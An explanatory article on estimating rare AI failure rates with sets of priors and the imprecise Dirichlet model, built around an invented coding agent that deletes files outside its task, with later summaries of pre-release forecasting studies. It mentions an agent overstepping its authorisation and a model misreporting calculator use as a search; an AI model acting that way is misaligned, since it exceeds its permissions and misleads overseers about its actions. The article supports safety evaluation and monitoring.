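# Estimating rare AI failure rates with sets of priors when deployment data contradict the estimate

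## Rare failures, priors and sets of priors

An AI system's failure rate is the probability that a session drawn from actual use contains a defined kind of failure. When failures are rare, direct evidence about the rate accumulates slowly, so an early estimate has to combine a few recorded failures with a judgement made before release. Bayesian statisticians express that judgement as a prior distribution, which spreads probability over the possible rates, and update it as data arrive. When people dispute the judgement, statisticians who work on imprecise probability use a set of priors and update each one. This produces a range of estimates, and if the set is suitable, the range widens when the data contradict the prior judgement.

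In an invented example, a developer releases a coding agent after estimating that it will take an unauthorised action, such as deleting a file outside its task, once in 10,000 sessions (a rate of 0.0001). Reviewers accept any rate from 0.00005 to 0.0002. They also disagree about how much weight to give the pre-release evidence, with some treating it as equivalent to 1,000 sessions of real use and others to as many as 20,000. An audit of 5,000 deployed sessions then finds 5 unauthorised actions. This rate of 0.001 is ten times the released estimate and five times the highest rate any reviewer accepts.

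### How much 5,000 sessions can settle

At a rate of 0.0001, an audit of 5,000 sessions finds half a failure on average, and about 61 audits in 100 find none. So a clean audit would have been weak evidence that the developer was right. The exact 95% upper bound after zero failures in n sessions is the rate u at which a clean audit would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

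For n = 5,000 this gives 0.000599. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small u the logarithm of 1 − u is very nearly −u, so u is close to 3/n, which here is 0.0006. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. An audit of 5,000 sessions with no failures is therefore still consistent with a rate six times the released estimate. To lower the bound to 0.0001, the developer would need 29,956 sessions without a failure, or roughly 47,000 with one failure.

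The actual audit found five failures, so the interval needs both a lower and an upper bound. In the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, the lower bound is the rate at which five or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper bound is the rate at which five or fewer would. For five failures in 5,000 sessions, the interval runs from about 0.0003 to 0.0023, a sevenfold spread. The number of failures limits the precision far more than the number of sessions does. Fifty failures in 50,000 sessions would give the same observed rate with an interval of 0.0007 to 0.0013.

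The audit's interval is too wide to determine the failure rate precisely, but all of it lies above 0.0002, the reviewers' highest figure. The audit therefore fits poorly with all of the reviewers' beliefs about the rate.

### Updating a single prior

The usual model for such counts is the binomial. If every session has the same probability p of a failure, and no session's outcome affects another's, the probability of k failures in n sessions is

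$$\binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The calculation starts from both assumptions, but they are questionable for a deployed agent because one user's faulty script could cause several failures in a row.

The prior is a distribution over p. A beta distribution is the convenient choice, because the updated distribution is then a beta as well. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, write it with two parameters that have plain meanings. The prior mean, y, is the failure rate that one expects before seeing the deployment data. The prior strength, s, is the number of imagined sessions that the prior estimate counts for when one averages it with data. In these terms the density is

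$$f(p) \propto p^{\,sy-1}(1-p)^{\,s(1-y)-1}.$$

(Walter and Coolen's own symbol for the strength is n⁽⁰⁾, and their s is the number of successes, so their formulas need translating.)

Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the binomial probability of the data. The exponents add: sy becomes sy + k, and s(1 − y) becomes s(1 − y) + n − k. The updated distribution, or posterior, is therefore a beta distribution with strength s + n and mean

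$$\frac{sy+k}{s+n} \;=\; \frac{s}{s+n}\cdot y \;+\; \frac{n}{s+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. Walter (2015), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference with Sets of Conjugate Priors*, interprets the prior as a hypothetical sample, which the update pools with the real one.

At the highest strength that any reviewer allows, the released estimate gives a prior with y = 0.0001 and s = 20,000, equivalent to 2 imagined failures in 20,000 sessions. The audit adds 5 failures in 5,000 sessions, for a total of 7 in 25,000, so the posterior mean is 0.00028. The prior has a weight of 0.8 in this mean and the audit 0.2. The central 95% posterior interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.0005, which excludes the observed rate of 0.001. The posterior probability that the true rate is 0.001 or higher is about 6 in a million.

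The mean of 0.00028 is odd because it is higher than any rate the reviewers accepted before the audit, but slightly lower than every rate in the exact interval computed from the audit alone.

### Prior-data conflict

This is a case of prior-data conflict, which means that the data would be surprising if the prior were right and the sample is too small to outweigh the prior. The definition includes sample size because the prior has little effect on the estimate when the sample is large enough. Had the audit covered 500,000 sessions and found 500 failures, the same prior would lead to a mean of 0.00097, close to the observed rate of 0.001, and the weight given to the pre-release evidence would not matter in practice. Augustin (2022), in *Statistics and Imprecise Probabilities*, quotes the statisticians Evans and Moshonov, who warn that such data should make one at least suspicious of the resulting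 inferences.

A single beta prior gives no way to express the suspicion. One of Walter's exercises starts with a prior mean of 0.75 and a strength of 8, followed by 16 trials. If 12 of them are successes, the data match the prior perfectly and the posterior mean stays at 0.75. If none is a success, the data contradict the prior as strongly as 16 trials can, and the posterior mean drops to 0.25. The variance of a beta distribution is its mean times one minus its mean, divided by its strength plus one. That comes to 0.0075 in both cases, down from about 0.021 before the data, so the spread of the posterior doesn't show whether the data agreed with the prior or contradicted it.

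Augustin gives a starker example with normally distributed data, a prior strength of 5 and a sample of 20. He pairs prior guesses of −0.1, −1 and −10 with sample means of 0.025, 0.25 and 2.5, respectively. The disagreement grows a hundredfold, but all three posteriors are identical, with mean 0 and the same variance. He concludes that conflict between sources of information goes beyond variability, so neither the variance nor any other feature of a single distribution can capture it.

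For rare failures, the spread of a beta distribution depends heavily on its mean. In the coding-agent example, the standard deviation rises with the audit from 0.00007 to 0.00011, but only because the mean rises. Relative to the mean, it falls from 71% to 38%. The posterior is exactly the same as if the prior and the audit had nearly agreed. Suppose the reviewers had expected a rate of 0.0003, again with a strength of 20,000, and the audit had found a single failure. The 6 imagined failures plus 1 real one would again make 7 in 25,000, giving the same posterior.

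The single prior would be defensible if the pre-release evidence had consisted of 20,000 sessions just like the deployed ones, with 2 failures among them. Pooling would then be correct, and 0.00028 would be a sensible estimate. The audit puts that premise in doubt. It found five failures where half a failure was expected, which is a reason to think that the imagined sessions were unlike the real ones or that somebody counted too many of them, but the formula keeps s at 20,000 whatever the audit finds.

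### Spread within a distribution, disagreement between distributions

A set of priors contains all the prior distributions that people judge compatible with what they know. For the coding agent, a natural set contains every beta prior with y between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and s between 1,000 and 20,000. Walter and Coolen note that the analyst may also add all weighted mixtures of these distributions, which makes the set convex. Much of the literature calls a closed and convex set of priors a credal set.

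Each distribution in the set assigns a probability to any given event. The smallest of these probabilities is the event's lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. (Strictly, they are the infimum and the supremum, since the set may not contain a distribution that attains the limit.) The imprecision of an estimate is the difference between its upper and lower values. Under a single beta prior, the probability that the next session fails equals the prior's mean. Before the audit, the lower probability of this failure is therefore 0.00005, the upper probability is 0.0002, and the imprecision is 0.00015.

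This gap and the 95% interval from earlier are both ranges of rates, but they measure different things. The 95% interval describes how uncertain the rate remains after someone accepts one prior and updates it with the data. The gap, or imprecision, describes how much the distributions from different priors disagree. After the audit, the prior with y = 0.0001 and s = 20,000 has a mean of 0.00028 and an interval of 0.0001 to 0.0005. With the same y but s lowered to 1,000, the mean is 0.00085 and the interval is 0.0003 to 0.0017, which comfortably includes the observed rate. Neither interval alone shows the disagreement over s, which appears only when the two are compared.

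The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the same distinction with a coin example based on one from the philosopher James Joyce. One coin is known to be fair and has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, and its bias is unknown. A single probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins, but a set of probabilities contains only 0.5 for the fair coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. A defender of single probabilities can answer that the next toss would change the two beliefs by different amounts. This is true in the beta model, where a mean of 0.5 moves much less with a strength of 1,000 than with a strength of 2. The answer helps less when people disagree about the strength, as the reviewers do.

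A wide range can come from conflicting evidence as well as from a shortage of evidence. Walley tentatively proposed measuring the amount of evidence by the gap between upper and lower probability. The encyclopedia article gives a counterexample in which two equally reliable witnesses disagree about a coin, one reporting a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. The range is then wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

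Averaging can introduce beliefs that nobody holds, which is a reason not to remove the disagreement by averaging or by putting a further distribution over y and s. Suppose two people each regard two events as independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average of their distributions gives each event a probability of 1/2, but it gives the two together 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. The average therefore treats the events as dependent, which both people reject.

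A further distribution has to come from somewhere too. Gong and Meng (2021), in *Rejoinder*, describe what happens when they ask a subject expert for a prior: the best answer they get is that the quantity is surely between 1 and 2, and to any question about how it is distributed in between, the expert has no idea. The usual fix is to assume a uniform distribution over the range. For the reviewers' range of rates, a uniform distribution gives a probability of 1/3 that the rate is below the released estimate of 0.0001. But one can express the same range as one failure in every 5,000 to 20,000 sessions. A uniform distribution over that scale gives 2/3. The reviewers have said nothing to favour either scale, and the choice between them doubles the probability. (The encyclopedia article reports an argument of this form from Chandler, with the pair of a quantity and its reciprocal.)

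### Walley's reason for sets

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, the 1991 book that did much to give the field its name, the statistician Peter Walley argued that when information is scarce, no amount of cleverness or care will single out one hypothesis as the likeliest, or one decision as the only sensible one: "There are limits to the power of reason." On this view, the reviewers' range reflects limited evidence rather than sloppy thinking, and a single prior would be more precise than their evidence supports. The philosopher Isaac Levi made a related point, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that a person may decline to name a number out of a clear judgement that any exact number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Others disagree. Schoenfield holds that evidence always supports some precise probability,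 and that people may use imprecise ones only because their capacity for computation is limited. This difference matters less than it might seem when reviewers dispute a failure rate, since all reviewers have limited capacity.

### The generalised Bayes rule

Updating a set of priors means applying Bayes' rule to every prior in it and keeping all the results, a procedure Walley named the generalised Bayes rule. For the coding agent, this means computing (sy + 5)/(s + 5,000) for every permitted pair of y and s; the values 0.00028 and 0.00085 above are two of the results. The lower and upper probabilities after the audit are the smallest and largest of these results. Walter and Coolen give an exact formula for how much the range widens when the data conflict with the priors, which depends on the gap between the largest and smallest s.

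It is worth keeping the whole set of distributions, not just its lower and upper values, because the bounds alone can lose information needed for updating. Walley (1999) shows this in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* with a football match that the home team can win, draw or lose. Suppose someone judges that a win is no more probable than a draw and a loss together, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. These judgements define a set of distributions in which the probability of a win is between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. If they then learn that the home team did not lose, updating this set gives a lower bound of 1/2 on the probability of a win. Updating every distribution that fits the bounds gives a lower bound of only 2/5. Similarly, if the reviewers recorded their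 range of prior means, 0.00005 to 0.0002, but not the strengths of the priors, nobody could work out what the audit implies.

According to Gong and Meng, the generalised Bayes rule is the only coherent way to update a set of probabilities, meaning that it keeps its user from accepting a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. It is also very conservative, because a prior under which five failures were extremely improbable stays in the set on equal terms with one under which they were unsurprising.

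If a set of priors starts out as complete ignorance, containing every possible distribution, no amount of data will narrow it. Gong and Meng regard this consequence as a flaw no less serious than incoherence. Suppose the reviewers put no limit on the mean y or strength s of their beta priors. The set would include a prior with a mean of 0.5 and a strength of a billion sessions, and after 5 failures in 5,000 sessions its mean would still be 0.5 to five decimal places. A similar prior exists for every other rate between 0 and 1, so the range would be the same after the audit as before. The reviewers' ceiling of 20,000 sessions is therefore a substantial assumption. Even people who trust no prior estimate need some limit on strength, which is why Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model allows every prior mean but fixes s.

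## Estimating a rate when no prior estimate is trusted

Suppose the reviewers decide that the pre-release tests resembled real use too little to be relied on. They drop both the developer's estimate of 0.0001 and their own range, and estimate the rate from the audit alone. The usual set of priors for this is the imprecise Dirichlet model. Walley (1996) introduced it with the example of predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag. The only evidence is the marbles already drawn, and nobody knows what the bag contains or even which colours are possible.

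### The set and its bounds

A beta distribution covers two outcomes, such as failure and no failure. The Dirichlet distribution extends it to any number K of categories, for example a failure-free session, a deleted file and a leaked password. If p_j is the probability that a session falls in category j, the density is

$$f(p_1,\dots,p_K) \propto p_1^{\,sy_1-1}\, p_2^{\,sy_2-1} \cdots p_K^{\,sy_K-1}.$$

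Here y_j is the prior mean for category j, and the prior means add up to 1. As before, s is the prior strength in imagined sessions. Updating adds the observed counts to the exponents. If k of n sessions fell in category j, the probability that the next session falls there is (k + sy_j)/(n + s).

The imprecise Dirichlet model contains every Dirichlet distribution with one fixed value of s. The prior means may be any positive numbers that add up to 1. The probability for a category is lowest as its prior mean approaches 0 and highest as it approaches 1, so the lower and upper probabilities are

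$$\underline{P} = \frac{k}{n+s}, \qquad \overline{P} = \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

The lower value is the proportion if none of the s imagined sessions fell in the category, and the upper value is the proportion if all of them did. Before any data arrive, the range is 0 to 1 for every category, whatever s is.

In Walley's example, six draws from the bag produce one red marble, two green and three blue. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red is between 0.125 and 0.375. The proportion of red marbles in the bag is much less certain. Lee's *example*, which works through Walley's calculations in the programming language R, gives a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.66 for that proportion.

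For the coding agent, also with s = 2, if an audit of 5,000 sessions had found no failures, the probability of a failure in the next session would be between 0 and 2/5,002, or about 0.0004. The actual audit found five failures, so the probability is between 5/5,002 and 7/5,002, or about 0.0010 to 0.0014. This whole range is above every rate the reviewers accepted before release, which is expected because the estimate no longer uses their beliefs.

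### Bounds that do not depend on the list of failure types

A single prior could also represent ignorance, and the obvious candidate is the uniform Dirichlet distribution, which treats all combinations of category probabilities as equally likely. It adds one imagined session to each category. With J failure types among K categories, the probability of a failure of any type is then

$$\frac{k+J}{n+K}.$$

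Suppose the audit finds no failures. If the auditors list a single failure type, there are two categories, and the formula gives 1/5,002, or about 0.0002. If they divide unauthorised actions into nine types, there are ten categories, and the formula gives 9/5,010, or about 0.0018. The agent and the audit results are the same in both cases, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from the auditors' list. Nobody believes the uniform prior with nine failure types, which is equivalent to imagining nine failures in ten sessions before the audit.

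Other standard priors reduce the problem without removing it. Jeffreys's prior adds half a session to each category, so the estimated failure rate after a clean audit is 0.0001 with one failure type and 0.0009 with nine. Perks's prior divides one imagined session equally among the categories, which gives 0.0001 and 0.00018 respectively. Haldane's prior is the limit as s goes to 0, and it gives the observed rate k/n for any list. But after a clean audit, that means a failure rate of exactly zero, held with certainty. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, rejects Haldane's prior for this reason, as too closely tied to the data.

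Walley required that conclusions from data not depend on the categories used to describe the observations and the events of interest. He called this the representation invariance principle. His model satisfies it because merging categories in a Dirichlet distribution gives another Dirichlet distribution with the same total prior strength, s. When nine failure types are merged into one, their counts are added together, and so are their shares of s. Since the model already contains every way of sharing out s, merging the types produces exactly the set of distributions that one would have built for a single type. After a clean audit, the range is 0 to 0.0004 whether the list has one failure type, nine or ninety, provided nobody changes s to suit the number of categories.

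However, the upper probability of any failure is not the sum of the upper probabilities of the separate types. After a clean audit, each of the nine types has an upper probability of 0.0004, and these sum to 0.0036. The upper probability of any failure is still 0.0004, because there are only two imagined failures in total, whichever types they belong to.

### Choosing s

The range has width s/(n + s), which is 1 before any data and 1/2 when n equals s, so s is the number of sessions needed to halve the initial width. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, describes s as a learning rate. The range narrows too quickly if s is near 0, where the model approaches Haldane's prior, and never narrows if s is unlimited. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2.

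The case for s = 1 rests on agreement with established methods. Bernard considers eight successes in ten trials and asks whether the chance of success is above one half. The frequentist answer is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the chance were one half. It depends on the rule for ending the trials and on whether one counts results exactly as extreme as the observed one. The possible p-values run from 0.011 to 0.055, so some versions of the test are significant at the customary 5% level and others are not. The standard Bayesian priors all give posterior probabilities within this range that the chance is at most one half. Walley's model with s = 1 gives the two ends of the range as its lower and upper probabilities. A smaller s would exclude some of these answers.

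With more complicated questions, s = 1 can be too small. Bernard analyses a table of 19 observations, each classified in two ways, and asks whether the two classifications are positively associated. Comparing the failure rates of two versions of an agent produces the same kind of table. Fisher's exact test gives 0.017 or 0.130, depending again on whether the observed table counts as extreme. The model's range is 0.025 to 0.088 with s = 1, which contains neither value, and 0.015 to 0.144 with s = 2, which contains both. There is also an argument for s = 2 when estimating an average. If auditors graded each session's harm on a scale with many steps and wanted the mean grade, a uniform prior on that mean would be a natural expression of ignorance. The set contains a close approximation to this prior only if s is at least 2.

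After a single observation, the lower probability that the next one falls in the same category is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. If the first session the auditors opened contained a failure, then with either value they would have to give the second at least a one-in-three chance of containing one. Several discussants of Walley's paper found this far too confident, and Walley shared some of their objections. A much larger s would avoid this problem but weaken every other conclusion. In 2006, Bernard described the choice of s as unsettled.

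For the coding agent, the choice of s matters most when the audit finds no failures. The upper probability is then 0.0002 with s = 1 and 0.0004 with s = 2. After five failures it is 0.0012 or 0.0014, a much smaller relative difference. Anyone using this model to report an audit with no failures should therefore state s next to the bound.

### The exact frequentist bound as a special case

With s = 1, the model also reproduces the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The prior least favourable to the agent puts its one imagined session among the failures. After k failures in n sessions it leads to a beta posterior with density proportional to

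$$p^{\,k}(1-p)^{\,n-k-1}.$$

The posterior probability that the rate exceeds u equals the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n sessions if the rate is u, by a standard identity between the beta and binomial distributions. The exact upper bound is the u that makes this chance 5%, so the two bounds are equal. If the audit finds no failures, the condition reduces to the equation behind the rule of three, and u is again 0.000599. Every other prior in the set gives a posterior probability below 5% to rates above this value.

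This 0.0006 is consistent with the upper probability of 0.0002 for the same audit and s, because 0.0002 is the mean of the least favourable posterior and 0.0006 is its 95th percentile. The mean is the probability that the next session fails.

Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, shows that the two-sided interval also matches the frequentist one. The lower limit comes from the most favourable prior and the upper limit from the least favourable, with 2.5% of the posterior probability beyond each. This gives the Clopper–Pearson interval, which for five failures in 5,000 sessions is 0.0003 to 0.0023.

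Walley also proves that the interval stays valid when the sample size was not fixed in advance. The usual derivation assumes that the auditors planned to examine exactly 5,000 sessions. If they had planned to stop at the fifth failure, the frequentist calculation would change. Walley's interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time under either plan, and under any other monotone plan. A plan is monotone if auditors who would stop at certain counts of failures and failure-free sessions would also stop at any larger counts. For a single failure rate, the model with s = 1 produces the same limits as the exact interval. Its advantage is that people may read the limits as probabilities and need not know why the audit ended when it did.

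With s = 2, the limits are more cautious. The least favourable prior has the same effect as adding one failed session to the audit before computing the exact bound. A clean audit of 5,000 sessions then counts as one failure in 5,001, and the 95% upper bound rises from 0.0006 to 0.00095.

### What happens when failures are rare

The lower probability stays at zero until the first failure occurs, however long the record. A million sessions without a failure would give a range of 0 to 0.000002. In *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees*, Troffaes and Coolen apply the model to engineering systems whose failure probabilities are often known only to within a factor of ten or more. They point out that reliability work is mostly concerned with the worst case, so the upper value is often the one that matters. That holds for a safety claim, but a lower value of zero is useless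 to someone who has to justify an expensive safeguard by showing that failures are a real possibility.

Large samples do not always remove the imprecision either. Bernard considers 100 observations with no occurrence of some event and asks whether the event's rate is above 0.001. With s = 1, the probability that the rate exceeds 0.001 ranges from 0 to 0.905. If the audit of the coding agent had been clean, the probability that its failure rate exceeds the developer's 0.0001 would likewise range from 0 to 0.61. The width of each range equals the probability of the observed count if the rate were exactly at the threshold, and at a rate of 0.0001 about 61 audits in 100 would be clean. The actual audit found five failures, which would be very unlikely at that rate, so the range is very narrow and the probability is above 0.9998 under every prior in the set. Bernard uses such examples to argue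 against the common claim that the choice of prior stops mattering with enough data.

The range for the next session, by contrast, has a width of s/(n + s), which for a given s depends only on the size of the audit. With s = 2, the width is 0.0004 after no failures, after five and after 2,500. This is because, in Martin's account of the model, each category receives a weight of k/(n + s), and the remaining s/(n + s) stays unassigned whatever the data were. A reader therefore cannot tell from the width whether the audit was surprising. Every set of priors with a single fixed strength has this limitation.

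### Nonparametric predictive inference

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative that uses no prior distributions. They represent each category as a segment of a wheel, with the order and sizes of the segments unknown. The n observations are lines that divide the wheel into n equal slices, and the next observation is equally likely to land in any slice. Lines from the same category lie next to each other. If k of the lines are failures, the k − 1 slices between them must belong to the failure segment, while the slices on either side may or may not. The probability that the next observation is a failure is therefore between (k − 1)/n and (k + 1)/n. If no failures have been recorded, any failure segment must fit within a single slice, so the range is 0 to 1/n.

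For 5,000 audited sessions, with all failures recorded as one type, the methods compare as follows.

| Failures found | Walley, s = 1 | Walley, s = 2 | Coolen and Augustin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.0002 | 0 to 0.0004 | 0 to 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.0002 to 0.0004 | 0.0002 to 0.0006 | 0 to 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.0010 to 0.0012 | 0.0010 to 0.0014 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 |

The lower probability stays at zero until a second failure of the same type occurs. This avoids overconfidence after a single observation, which Walley's discussants disliked. Coolen and Augustin also reject the representation invariance principle. They find it reasonable for single probabilities, but think a more detailed description of the data should reduce precision, much as a statistical model with more parameters needs more data. If the auditors recorded the five failures as five different types, the lower probability that the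 next session repeats one of those types would fall from 0.0008 to zero, because each type would have occurred only once. Walley's model would still give 0.0010.

Coolen and Augustin's strongest point concerns new kinds of failure. With s = 2, Walley's upper probability for a new kind of outcome is 0.0004, however varied the past failures were. Coolen and Augustin's is also 0.0004 if all five failures were of one type, but 0.0012 if each was of a different type. It does seem reasonable to expect further kinds of failure when almost every past failure was different. For an agent with many ways to exceed its instructions, the probability of a new kind of failure may matter as much as the total failure rate.

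The method has a narrower range of uses because it predicts future sessions but gives no distribution for the failure rate itself. Coolen (2006), in *On probabilistic safety assessment in the case of zero failures*, applies the approach to safety records without any failures. Like Walley's model, the method relies on the audit catching every failure.

### Putting prior evidence back

Both methods discard any information from the pre-release tests. After a clean audit, Walley's upper value with s = 2 would be 0.0004, twice the highest rate any reviewer had accepted. If the tests deserved even modest trust, that value is more pessimistic than the evidence as a whole supports.

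Troffaes and Coolen suggest asking experts for a set of prior means and using it in place of all possible ones. For a rare failure, this can make the estimates far too low if s stays at 2. Suppose the reviewers restore their range of 0.00005 to 0.0002 and the audit finds no failures in 5,000 sessions. The lower estimate is then 2 × 0.00005/5,002, or about 0.00000002, and the upper is about 0.00000008. Both are about 2,500 times smaller than the reviewers' original rates, although 5,000 clean sessions are weak evidence against any of those rates. The estimates fall so far because a strength of 2 gives the reviewers' range the weight of only two imagined sessions, which would contain almost no failures at such low rates. Setting s to 1 or 2 is suitable only when the prior means are unrestricted. If the reviewers restrict the means, they also have to decide how many sessions their evidence is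 worth.

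## Expressing a disputed estimate as a set of priors

The simplest set of priors for a disputed failure rate needs two intervals, one for the prior mean y and one for the prior strength s. Here y is the agent's expected failure rate in real use, and s is the number of sessions of real use that the evidence for that rate counts as. Two reviewers may both expect one failure in 10,000 sessions, although one has studied a large test that closely imitated real use and the other is guessing from an older version of the agent. They have the same y, but the first reviewer has a larger s.

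### Asking for a rate and for its weight

Reviewers can usually name a rate, as long as everyone counts in the same unit. Few people have an opinion about imagined sessions. It is easier to ask them about a hypothetical audit, before the real one takes place: if 5,000 sessions contained 5 failures, what would your estimate be then? Call the answer e. Rearranging the formula for the posterior mean gives the strength that the answer implies:

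$$s = \frac{k - ne}{e - y}.$$

With y = 0.0001, a reviewer who answers 0.00028 treats the pre-release evidence as equivalent to 20,000 sessions. An answer of 0.0004 implies 10,000 sessions, and 0.00085 implies 1,000.

Deriving the strength from the range of rates is riskier. Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, ask an expert for the most likely rate and for bounds that hold with "virtual certainty", which they interpret as a probability of about 99%. These answers determine a single beta distribution. If the bounds are 0.25 and 0.75 and the most likely value is 0.5, its strength is 24. The method suits an expert who is that certain of the bounds, but the reviewers' range is a collection of different people's best estimates, and none of them claimed to be 99% sure that the rate lies inside it. For the coding agent,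 with bounds of 0.00005 and 0.0002 and a most likely rate of 0.0001, the method gives a strength of about 130,000 sessions, more than six times the highest strength any reviewer allowed. Five failures in 5,000 sessions would then raise the estimate only to about 0.00014.

Evans and colleagues also exclude beta distributions whose density becomes infinite at 0 or 1. For a mean of 0.0001, this rules out any strength below 10,000, including the sceptical reviewers' 1,000. Weak priors about rare failures do have a strange shape. With y = 0.0001 and s = 1,000, half of the probability lies below a rate of 0.0000006, but the rate still has about a 1 in 40 chance of being 0.001 or higher. That small chance allows the estimate to rise quickly after five failures.

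Some reviewers can say only that they are, for example, 80% sure the rate is below some bound. That doesn't determine y or s, so the analysis has to use conservative Bayesian inference instead.

Combining every permitted y with every permitted s is a further assumption. Suppose there are only two reviewers, an optimist with y = 0.00005 and s = 20,000, and a sceptic with y = 0.0002 and s = 1,000. After a clean audit of 5,000 sessions, their estimates would be 0.00004 and 0.000033, so they would nearly agree. A set built from the two full intervals also includes the optimist's y with the sceptic's s, and the sceptic's y with the optimist's s. After the same audit, its estimates range from 0.000008 to 0.00016. If nobody would defend those extra combinations, the analyst should keep the reviewers' actual pairs. The full intervals are better when the reviewers disagree about the rate and the weight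 for unrelated reasons.

### Keeping the reviewers' views apart

A panel could average its answers instead. The midpoint of the reviewers' strengths is 10,500 sessions. With y = 0.0001, this gives an estimate of 0.00039 after five failures, while the reviewers at the two extremes would estimate 0.00028 and 0.00085. The average matches neither view and hides a threefold disagreement. It also depends on whether the panel averages failures per session or sessions per failure. The midpoint of 0.00005 and 0.0002 failures per session is 0.000125, but the midpoint of the equivalent 20,000 and 5,000 sessions per failure is 12,500, or a rate of 0.00008.

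Averaging people's estimates helps when their errors are independent, because errors in opposite directions cancel. It helps much less when everyone has relied on the same pre-release tests, since a flaw in the tests pushes all the estimates in the same direction.

If the panel keeps the full range, one extreme reviewer can determine how wide it is. If somebody on the panel said 0.01, the upper end would rise fiftyfold. The panel can therefore reasonably ask anyone who proposes a prior to name the evidence or mechanism behind it, and record the answer next to the numbers.

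### Estimates from replayed conversations

The method that produced the reviewers' best estimates affects how wrong those estimates could be. One method tests a new model on what users have recently asked an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's version, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method samples recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next response. A language model with fixed instructions then grades the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real traffic, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

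The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about using a tool. They revised these forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

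OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The paper also reports that tail errors "can be roughly 10x larger", which might mean a factor of 10 or of 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

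According to Williams and colleagues, the largest errors arose mainly because the replay did not reproduce the production system closely enough. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. By their published figures, nine of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low.

One can forecast with much less work by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. Deployment Simulation was closer to the truth than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times between releases. The previous agent's failure rate, if the developer knows it, is therefore a serious second candidate for y.

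These forecasts all concern chat. Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because its actions change files and depend on outside services. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to tell a real continuation from a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without those aids, the rate was only 11.6%. This is good evidence that the simulations were realistic, but it does not show how accurate forecasts for a new agent would be.

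The estimate also needs converting from sessions to responses, because Deployment Simulation counts single responses. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a coding session contains 20 responses, one failure in 10,000 sessions is one in 200,000 responses, so the released estimate would be right at that limit.

### Estimates for rarer failures

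For rarer failures, developers have to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but nonzero even if a handful of responses show no failure. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

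One experiment generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. It used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all forecasts, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so those off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, which makes such large ratios easier to produce.

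The highest elicitation probability describes the single worst query, so it cannot serve as y. Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability R that at least one of n queries produces a failure, if each receives one response. When no single query dominates the risk, this converts to an average rate:

$$y \approx \frac{-\ln(1-R)}{n}.$$

A failure rate of 0.0001 per session gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 sessions. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of R were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. A developer could use such a forecast to judge whether a failure is likely to occur at all, but the interval for y would be very wide.

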